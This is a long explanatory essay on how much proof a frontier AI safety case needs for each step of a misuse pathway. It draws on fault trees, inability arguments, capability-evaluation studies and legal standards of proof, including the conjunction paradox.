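# How much proof a safety case needs at each step of a misuse pathway

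## What a safety case for a dangerous capability has to show

A safety case is a reasoned explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a large decision such as opening a plant or releasing a product. A reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator then decides. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and defence have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

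People might misuse such models, for example to help them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid's computers. Causing harm of this kind usually takes a series of steps, and tests of the model often cover only some of them. The developer still has to make a single decision about release, so when writing a safety case, it has to decide how much to prove about each step.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of a safety case. The scope is the setting in which the case holds, including who has access to the model and which safeguards are in place. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. A safety case differs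 from a checklist because it concerns an outcome. A developer can follow every recommended practice and still have no safety case if nobody has explained why those practices make the system safe enough.

### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents did much to spread them. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster among the events that made industries reconsider how they managed safety. Those industries already had standards, but these were often prescriptive codes that a company could obey without asking what else might go wrong. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in July 1988. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that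 regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

British nuclear licences now carry a similar duty for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). In defence, the Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), gives the definition that writers on AI tend to copy, in which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues list aviation among the industries where safety cases are common, but according to Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021), aviation regulators did not yet widely require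 them, and some operators had adopted them anyway.

Safety cases have a mixed record. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave's earlier analysis of the crash had led to a proposal that engineers write "risk cases" instead of safety cases, so that reviewers would look for ways a system could fail. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

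The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer might argue that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on the subject the same year. Its *Safety cases at AISI* records that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both already written something of the kind into their policies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) then provided a draft template for cyberattack risks, and by June 2025 the institute's *Safety Cases* series included a worked example for safeguards against misuse.

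Companies have moved more slowly. OpenAI called for structured safety documentation only in September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said it should be in place before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the blogger thezvi examined in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

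### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Whatever notation a developer uses, the skeleton is much the same. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or an expert's judgement. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, or might not follow from its evidence. For a misuse case a fragment might look like this:

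```
CLAIM      Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable
           risk that a novice causes harm H.
  ARGUMENT   A novice cannot cause H without completing step B,
             and the model gives too little help with B.
    CLAIM      The model gives too little help with B.
      ARGUMENT   A model that could help enough with B
                 would pass test T.
        EVIDENCE   The model failed test T.
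        DEFEATER   The testers may not have brought out
                   the model's full ability.
```

The defeater is a reason to doubt what was inferred from the test result, even if the result itself is correct. A developer who finds one has to answer it with more evidence or weaken the claim. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends searching for "countercases", and adds that a failed search is useful evidence only if the searchers were capable and had good reason to succeed.

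Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A *control* argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system reliably behaves as intended, even though it could cause the catastrophe. A *deference* argument is based on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned at least as much credibility as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful.

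For misuse, a developer first argues inability, meaning that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once that argument fails, the developer needs safeguards against misuse. These are mostly a matter of control, though a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also raises questions of trustworthiness. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* observes that every developer who calls a model safe because of a capability test is already making an inability argument. The institute also warns that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger level.

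The standard inability argument in Clymer and colleagues rests on six claims. The first is that a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has listed the strategies that users or the system itself could pursue if nobody restricted it. The second is that the team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out the strategies. The third is that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the task, and the fourth is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. The fifth is that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The sixth is that the red team is about as good as real users at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues single out the sixth claim as hard to justify, since no red team thinks of everything.

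### The objection from safety engineers

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argued that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. In established practice, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas AI developers tend to train a model, test it, and then argue from what the tests did not find. Nobody would accept that for an aircraft, they say, because an aircraft is safe to fly as a result of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. Documents from older industries support their account of established practice. The defence guidance starts a safety case at the concept stage, and the nuclear regulator expects a valid one for each stage of a facility's life.

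Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how safety cases are constructed. In one version of the cyber template, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, for example thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known hazard, such as a wrongly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when the damage passes that line. Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read risk cases alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues answer that the Ministry of Defence has considered risk cases and rejected them. They argue that if AI developers adopt none of the working techniques, the use of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to trust safety cases for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi,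 Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reach the related conclusion that new safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it.

There seems to be no published reply to Feakins and colleagues, but other documents partly answer their criticism. The AI Security Institute had already called its template a proof of concept and said that a full case would also cover a company's safety culture and staff training. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 bring safety cases into model training, which partly addresses the complaint about timing. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

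The complaint about timing looks right, and it matters in practice for misuse. A developer who kept certain material out of the training data would have a reason, apart from any test, to expect the model to fail at the step that needs that material. But even a safety case that covered the model's whole life would need a claim about what the finished model enables a person to do, and it would still be unclear which steps that claim has to cover.

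### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

Two legal terms are useful here. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the matter stays unproved. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that courts need such a rule because they cannot leave a case undecided. The standard of proof is how much support a claim needs before the court accepts it. The best-known example is "beyond a reasonable doubt", which applies in criminal trials.

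There is a fair amount of agreement on the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) also places the burden on the developer, following nuclear power and other high-risk industries. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

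The standard, meaning how sure anyone must be that the claim is true, is less settled and is easily confused with a risk limit. *Affirmative safety* suggests, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% for a catastrophe during the period of deployment. These limits are part of the claim, because they set how small the risk has to be. Two developers might both claim that the risk is under 1 in 100,000, with one barely persuaded of it and the other almost certain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also notes that developers often present the top claim as a plain yes or no, when in practice they often cannot make such a statement without qualification.

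The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Ruling a capability in means showing that the model has it, and a few clear successes on a realistic task may be enough. Ruling it out is harder, because a model may fail a test either because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not manage to get it to. Sometimes a developer can do neither. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It applied its strictest controls because of that possibility, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the burden of proof lies with the developer, OpenAI was right to do so, because a developer should then treat any capability that nobody has ruled out as present.

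"Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's safety policy requires more safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower threshold, "High", could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new pathways and needs safeguards during development as well. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case also has to justify the threshold, by explaining why a model below it is safe enough.

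### One verdict, several steps

Misuse causes harm only if every step of the chain succeeds. Tests cover some of those steps, but the safety case ends in a single verdict. The cautious-sounding instruction to "prove every step" can mean two different things.

Suppose a certain kind of actor must both obtain materials (step A) and turn them into a working weapon (step B) to cause harm. Testers find that the model is very helpful for A but almost useless for B. If "prove every step" means proving that the model fails at each step, the developer cannot meet the requirement, because the model helps with A. If it means proving whatever the case claims about each step, the developer can concede A, claim only that B is out of reach, and put all its effort into proving that claim.

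If a harm requires both step A and step B, a developer can show that it cannot happen by ruling out either one, whereas showing that it can happen requires establishing both. But to rule out step B, the developer has to support three claims: this kind of actor cannot do B unaided, the model does not supply enough of what is missing, and there is no way around B. If any of these is false, the argument fails.

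The stricter reading does protect against testing errors. If the testers have misjudged B, a model that also fails at A still leaves the actor with an obstacle, whereas a developer who has conceded A is relying on B alone. But applied as a general rule, the stricter reading would mean rejecting a model for explaining what any library explains, even where B stops everyone who gets that far.

The two readings also differ when a test is missing. If nobody had tested the model on A, the case would have a gap on the stricter reading but not on the other, because there no part of the argument relies on what the model can do at A. The inability argument in Clymer and colleagues is compatible with the less strict reading. It requires that a system which fails the proxy tasks be unable to carry out the strategy, and a single task could meet that requirement if it stood in for an essential step.

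## Setting out the pathway: steps, alternative routes and actors

Whether a step is essential depends on the rest of the pathway, so a developer has to set out the pathway before deciding what to test. A mistake at this stage is serious because testing the wrong step, however carefully, does not help the safety case.

A workable order is to name the harm, the actor, the steps, the routes through each step, and finally what the actor can already do without the model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow nearly the same order in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They pick a scenario by its actor, target and type of attack, break it into steps, and estimate the risk without AI before estimating what a model adds.

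### The harm and the actor

The harm has to be specific enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual on tracing the causes of failures, warns that analysts define this starting event wrongly surprisingly often, which makes the whole analysis wrong. It advises writing down the criteria for the event first.

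The steps needed for misuse can depend on the size of the harm. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the biological scenarios behind companies' capability thresholds are far larger. A step required to attack a whole city may not be needed to attack one building, so a safety case built around the larger harm can leave the smaller one unexamined.

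A safety case needs to state the actor's level of skill and resources, because a claim such as "the model does not help enough with step B" could be true for one actor and false for another. For biology, Anterola and colleagues use four tiers: a novice with basic science, a semi-skilled person with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with a laboratory, and a state programme. Companies' thresholds already distinguish between actors in this way. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is about help to novices, while "Critical" is partly about help to experts.

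There are far more scenarios than anyone can analyse. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, using standard lists of actors, targets and attack types. They drop those that are rare or unrealistic and favour those where AI seems likely to make a difference. That is sensible, but in a safety case, dropping a combination amounts to a small claim that it adds little to the risk, and a reviewer can fairly ask for the reason.

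### Working back from the harm

Safety engineers find the steps with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through its causes. According to the handbook, analysts should work back in small stages. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap has failed or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who went straight to a fault at the water company would miss the causes in between.

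The two main kinds of junction are AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while any one of the events below an OR gate is enough. In a tree for misuse, the unwanted event is the harm, and the events at the bottom are things the attacker manages to do. Necessary steps, without which the harm cannot occur on that pathway, go under an AND gate. Routes are alternative ways to complete a step or get around it, and they go under an OR gate.

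From here on, we use an invented example in which causing some harm H takes four steps, with two routes through the third.

```
HARM H: the actor completes ALL of these
  Step 1   Plan the attack
  Step 2   Obtain the materials
  Step 3   Get the product made, by EITHER route
             Route 3a   Make it oneself
             Route 3b   Supply the materials to a contractor
                        who does not know the purpose
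  Step 4   Deploy the product
```

As a formula, the harm is 1 AND 2 AND (3a OR 3b) AND 4. Multiplying out the bracket gives two complete ways to cause it:

```
(1 AND 2 AND 3a AND 4)   OR   (1 AND 2 AND 3b AND 4)
```

Engineers call each of these a minimal cut set, which is a set of events that together produce the unwanted event, but would not if any one of them were missing. For misuse, a minimal cut set is one complete route to the harm with no unnecessary steps.

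Preventing the harm requires blocking every recipe. Steps 1, 2 and 4 appear in both recipes, so blocking any one of them is enough. Route 3a appears only in the first, so a developer who shows that the actor cannot make the product has not ruled out the second. Blocking step 3 prevents the harm only if 3a and 3b are both out of reach. In general, a pathway is closed only when every route through at least one necessary step is closed.

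The handbook also defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees safety. "Path" in this term has nothing to do with the attacker's path. The example has four minimal path sets: step 1 alone, step 2 alone, step 4 alone, and routes 3a and 3b together. An inability argument has to show that every event in at least one of these sets is absent.

Anterola and colleagues apply this logic to biological attacks. Their chain has six stages, and they put OR gates at two of them, acquisition and delivery, because an actor could get through each in several ways. An analyst who represents such a stage by the difficulty of a single route underestimates the attacker's chances. They add that experts still disagree about whether those two stages have enough workable alternatives, and that the answer may depend on the actor.

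### Testing whether a step is necessary

A plausible list of steps can include unnecessary ones. Analysts can test each step by looking for an actor who could cause the harm without performing it. Such an actor might buy the result, delegate the step to someone else, replace it with a different technique or a machine, or skip it and accept a cruder attack.

Applying the test to the example changes how the developer describes step 3. "Make the product" is not necessary, because a contractor could do it, but "get the product made" is, at least if there is no finished product to buy or steal. If there were one to steal, a thief could skip steps 2 and 3, and the tree would have a third recipe consisting of planning, theft and deployment. Step 2 would then no longer be necessary, even though the step itself had not changed. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for the whole tree whenever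 somebody finds a new route. The rest of the example assumes that nobody can buy or steal the finished product.

The answers also depend on the actor, since a rich novice can pay others to do work that a poor one would have to learn. The answers change over time too. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help with more easily.

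Murray and colleagues have several rules for breaking a pathway into steps. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but are not necessary, and steps that could fail only for reasons already counted at an earlier step. Both rules suit safety cases well. An unnecessary step is especially dangerous in an inability argument, because even if a developer proves that the actor cannot complete it, the actor may still be able to cause the harm.

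They also have a rule against steps whose outcomes would lead the attacker down different paths, because branching complicates the estimates. This rule is harder to carry over to a safety case, where those branches are often what matters, so the developer should draw them.

It is difficult to decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier to test and for an expert to judge, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed breakdown inevitably misses some real possibilities. An expert asked whether an attacker will get into a network can draw on knowledge of how often attackers succeed by any means, but loses the benefit of that knowledge when asked about one particular means. One way to keep the advantages of narrow steps while covering missed possibilities is to draw the known routes in detail and add a branch labelled "any other route", which then needs its own evidence. That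 evidence may be only that a capable team looked for alternatives and found none, but the reviewer can at least see that the argument depends on it.

### What the actor can do without the model

The last part of the procedure is the baseline, which is what the actor could do unaided. Suppose the two actors in the example compare as follows.

| | Novice | Trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: plan | Manages alone | Manages alone |
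| Step 2: obtain materials | Manages alone, with effort | Manages alone |
| Route 3a: make the product | Very unlikely to succeed | Usually succeeds |
| Route 3b: use a contractor | Very unlikely to succeed, because the novice cannot write a usable specification | Usually succeeds |
| Step 4: deploy | Might succeed | Might succeed |

A bottleneck is a necessary step that an actor is very unlikely to complete without help. Step 3 is a bottleneck for the novice, but the trained actor has none.

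Suppose the model fails a test on step 2, obtaining the materials. This does not show that the novice cannot cause the harm, because the novice can obtain the materials without the model. The test measures only how much the model helps, so if the actor can do the step alone, repeating the test does not strengthen the safety case.

A model's failure at route 3a would be relevant to the safety case but not enough, because a model that is useless to someone struggling at the laboratory bench might still write an excellent specification for a contractor. The two abilities need separate tests.

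The baseline also matters when a model passes a test on step 1. The model has not necessarily given the novice any uplift, meaning an increase in the chance of success, because the novice could already plan the attack.

Baselines are easier to establish for cyberattacks, which have incident reports and breach records, than for biological attacks. As a small check on their reviewers, Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve baseline estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert. In biology, Anterola and colleagues note, sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that analysts have to ask how a hypothetical actor would fare at a step that nobody has been seen to attempt. The developer also has to say what "unaided" includes. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares the model with the tools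 available in 2021, which is stricter for the developer than a comparison with everything available today.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for the difficult phases of cyberattacks in real cases. The team, from Google DeepMind, started from more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. Drawing on these and on records of past incidents, they chose seven typical attack chains:

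- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws not yet publicly known
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They divided each chain into the same seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

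The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from detailed reconstructions of attacks by analysts at Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence business. To check the list, they surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase of each attack without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted any phase that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck. Weaponisation, the preparation of the attack tools, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven.

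This is a useful way to find where AI could save attackers the most effort, which was its purpose, but an inability argument needs a different kind of bottleneck. Every serious attacker may complete a phase that takes up a third of the budget, while a novice may fail at one that takes up very little of it. The survey also did not cover whether an attacker could get around a phase. Murray and colleagues, who borrow from the framework, prefer to estimate the likelihood of success at each step. They think this identifies bottlenecks just as well and applies to more kinds of risk. For safety cases they seem to be right, provided the estimate is for a particular actor.

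The framework's most durable finding is probably that existing tests have gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations focused on exploiting software flaws and did little to test reconnaissance, evading detection, or persistence (keeping access once inside). They assembled 50 unpublished challenges and ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% on exploitation. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date. But a developer who had tested only exploitation would have wrongly concluded that the model was weak at every phase.

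Rodriguez and colleagues also judged that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. A model can do that by helping with steps attackers can already manage. An argument based on bottlenecks would not cover this, so a developer worried about the number of attacks needs a separate claim about that number.

### The case for looking at the whole chain

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument in biology against judging a model by one part of the chain. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, they review research on whether language models give people dangerous biological information, and argue that access to information is usually an early stage. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the result. They found no empirical study that connected better information to success at those later stages.

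Peppin and colleagues also criticised how researchers had measured information access. One early study had students use language models to plan an attack and concluded that the models could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it did not compare the students with people using only the internet. A later study at RAND, a research organisation, made that comparison. It randomly assigned 45 participants, working in teams, to use the internet with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI's study with 100 participants found no significant uplift either. Peppin and colleagues recommended analysing the whole chain, with a proper baseline, and concluded that the models of the day did not pose an immediate risk.

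That conclusion was about the models of 2024, and the companies have since become more cautious. Since May 2025, Anthropic has treated its leading models as if they had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5, though neither had firm proof that the threshold had been reached. The argument about the chain has held up better, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It helps a developer only if they can show that a particular later step remains out of reach, because the mere existence of later steps shows only that there is more to investigate.

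Anterola and colleagues (2026) accept that large gains in information may barely affect the overall risk while the physical stages and those that need hands-on skill remain hard. But they argue that these obstacles are already weakening, citing systems that automate experimental design or guide people through laboratory work in real time. None of these systems has shown a complete weapons pathway. They conclude that a developer may rely on a bottleneck only for a limited time and has to keep monitoring it. It seems right to treat any claim that a step is out of reach in the same way.

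Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, disagree with Peppin and colleagues more directly. They judged that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven steps in a standard biological chain easier. In their view, making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain, and new technology can let an actor bypass some steps altogether. They say Peppin and colleagues hold that a tool adds real risk only if it affects the chain on its own. The 2024 paper doesn't make a claim that strong. It asked for evidence about how tools interact with the rest of the chain.

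*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare the biological risk from the many actors with few resources and the few with great resources. It assumes that an actor's chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power, and that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. In this model, when a pathway has many necessary steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though such actors are rare. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

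How far this supports Qureshi and colleagues depends on which steps become easier. If a novice has no realistic chance at step 3 by either route, making steps 1, 2 and 4 trivial does not help that novice. If step 3 is merely difficult, making the other steps easier lets more people reach it, and some will complete it. Bypassing a step is more serious because it can remove the obstacle on which a safety case depends. Qureshi and colleagues say that the judgements about ESM3 are subjective. These judgements are a good reason to look for combined effects, but they do not show how large those effects are.

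### How developers draw pathways wrongly

The most damaging mistake is to miss a route, because it makes the pathway look safer than it is. As Stamatelatos and colleagues stress, a fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst thought realistic, and the finished diagram doesn't show which ones the analyst missed. In the example, a team of laboratory scientists might spend months on route 3a and never think of the contractor, because they are used to making things themselves. Someone who knows procurement might see route 3b at once. This is a reason to have people with different backgrounds look for routes, and to have some of them look for flaws in the tree after others have drawn it.

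It is also a mistake to use one actor to represent all of them. Google DeepMind's survey used a median Google expert to make its estimates comparable, which is reasonable for comparing costs. In a safety case, the same choice would hide the steps that stop novices. Anterola and colleagues let the chance of success at each stage depend on the actor's tier in their biological model, but not in the attack phases of their cyber model. They give a good reason for doing so in the biological model: a team skilled enough to get through one laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next.

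In the example, the developer needs separate assessments for the novice and the trained actor, because showing that the novice cannot get past step 3 does not show whether the trained actor can. It may not even rule out every novice, since one who recruits a trained friend no longer counts as a novice in the tree.

The remaining mistake is to divide the pathway into steps that match the existing tests. This is tempting because a step with a benchmark looks well understood. In biology, according to Anterola and colleagues, most tests focus on forming ideas and on parts of designing or enhancing an agent. Formulation and delivery have no agreed AI-specific tests, even though these stages have the gravest potential consequences.

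A pathway borrowed from one kind of attack may not fit another. To illustrate an attack that takes over a company's network, Anterola and colleagues used step-by-step estimates that other researchers had made for ransomware. The ransomware study found that AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code, but in tests of the network takeover, the difficult phases were moving between machines and getting data out. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call their result a placeholder.

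The practical remedy is to draw the tree before looking at the list of available tests, then mark each step as tested, partly tested or untested. A step that has no test stays in the tree, marked untested.

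## What courts require for each element of an offence or claim

A fault tree shows which steps an actor has to complete, but not how much proof a claim about each step needs. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for centuries. Most crimes and civil claims consist of several facts, and the court has to reach one verdict even though the evidence is better for some facts than for others.

### The elements of a theft

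Lawyers call the facts that make up an offence or claim its elements. *The Declining Utility of Analyzing Burdens of Persuasion* (Allen, 2018) gives the example of theft, which means taking and carrying away another person's property with the intent to deprive the owner of it permanently. If a student rides off on a neighbour's bicycle, the prosecution has to prove that the student took it, that it belonged to someone else, and that the student meant to keep it from the owner for good.

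Camera footage might prove that the student took the bicycle, and a receipt might prove who owned it. But if the jurors think the student may have meant to return it that evening, they have to acquit, however sure they are of the rest. More footage of the student riding away would not help, because nobody doubts that part. The prosecution does not have to prove why the student wanted a bicycle, because motive is not an element of theft.

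In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held this in *In re Winship* (1970), which concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. The New York judge accepted that the evidence might not meet that standard, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, meaning that guilt was more likely than not. The judge sent the boy to a training school, where he could have stayed for up to six years. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that children accused of crimes are entitled to the same standard of proof as adults.

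Justice Harlan, who agreed with the majority, wrote that the standard is high in criminal cases because American society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. In most civil cases, a mistake in either direction seems about equally bad, so the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

Under *Winship*, the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, so the defence needs to raise a reasonable doubt about only one and can concentrate on the weakest. The Court did not address the case where a jury is sure enough of each element separately but still doubts that all of them are true together.

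### The conjunction paradox

Theorists have mostly discussed this problem in civil cases, where the standard is easier to express as a number. They usually treat "more likely than not" as a probability above 0.50. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm. Jurors put the probability of negligence at 0.70 and of causation at 0.60, the figures used in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* (Clermont, 2018). Each element meets the standard, but if the two are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other, the probability that both are true is only 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

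| | Caused the harm (0.60) | Did not cause the harm (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligent (0.70)** | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| **Not negligent (0.30)** | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The defendant is liable only if both elements are true. That is the most likely of the four combinations, with a probability of 0.42, but the other three add up to 0.58. Allen and Lively (2004) explain in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases* that a mistake about any element makes the whole verdict wrong, so errors accumulate. If juries found for the plaintiff in 100 cases like this one, and their estimates were accurate, about 58 of the verdicts would be wrong.

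*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces the paradox to a conflict between two rules. Under the first, a plaintiff who proves each element to the required standard wins. Under the second, the plaintiff wins only if the whole claim meets that standard. When each element meets the standard but the whole claim does not, the outcome depends on whether the jury considers the elements separately or the claim as a whole.

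More elements make the gap wider. If a claim has three independent elements, each with a probability of 0.60, the whole claim has a probability of 0.216. With four independent and equally likely elements, each would need a probability above 0.84 for the claim to pass 0.50, and with ten, each would need more than 0.93. The problem also arises in criminal cases. Courts do not usually put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but if it meant 0.90, three independent elements that just met it would give a probability of guilt of about 0.73.

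### Letting the weakest element decide

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the modern debate in 1977 by arguing that ordinary probability is the wrong tool for trials. Cohen held that ordinary probability deals with how often repeatable events happen, while a court reconstructs an event that happened once. He proposed a different kind of probability, under which a combination of facts is as probable as the least probable of them. Under this rule, the claim in the example would have a probability of 0.60, and the plaintiff would win.

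Clermont reaches the same result from a theory of belief, in which 0.70 measures how well the evidence proves a fact and the remaining 0.30 need not be belief that the fact is false. A juror might believe to a degree of 0.40 that the defendant was negligent and to a degree of 0.20 that the defendant was not, and leave the other 0.40 uncommitted because the evidence is thin. The plaintiff would win on that element, since belief exceeds disbelief. To combine elements, Clermont borrows a rule from fuzzy logic, a system for reasoning with vague terms. Under this rule, a series of facts is proved only as well as its least-proved fact, just as a man who is tall to a degree of 0.70 and smart to a degree of 0.60 is both tall and smart to a degree of 0.60.

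Allen objects that this confuses vagueness with uncertainty. Someone can know exactly how tall and how smart a man is and still find the words "tall" and "smart" vague. A juror who wonders whether a driver went through a red light is uncertain about a fact. The driver either did or did not, and the juror may be wrong. Using a different kind of logic does not make that mistake less likely. Allen imagines a claim with six independent elements, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. The weakest-element rule would rate the whole claim as highly as any one element, but the chance that all six are true is only about 9%.

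Clermont also argues that the ordinary rule would make historical knowledge impossible. If a historian believes each of ten linked facts to a degree of 0.90, multiplying those degrees gives about 0.35, yet nobody would reject the account for that reason. But the facts in a good historical account support one another, so it is a mistake to multiply the degrees as if the facts were independent.

Ordinary probability sometimes gives the same answer as Clermont's rule. Schwartz and Sober point out that nobody can breach a duty of care that does not exist. If the probability of a breach is 0.60, the probability of both a duty and a breach is also 0.60. The probability that all the elements are true equals that of the weakest element when its truth guarantees the truth of the others. In all other cases, the weakest element's probability is only an upper limit on the probability of the whole.

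Even Clermont keeps the multiplication rule for predictions, such as when a judge must estimate the odds of several future events before granting an injunction. This exception would matter for a safety case, which makes a claim about the future.

### Agreement among jurors

Saul Levmore, a law professor, suggested that the agreement of several jurors makes up for the missing probability. One of his arguments uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. So when a whole jury agrees that the defendant was negligent, negligence may be much more likely than any one juror thinks.

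Levmore also argues that requiring a supermajority of jurors can remove the paradox. If nine of twelve jurors must agree, their estimates for an element might range from just above 0.50 to 1.00. If the average is 0.75 for each of two elements, the probability of both is about 0.56, which is still above 0.50.

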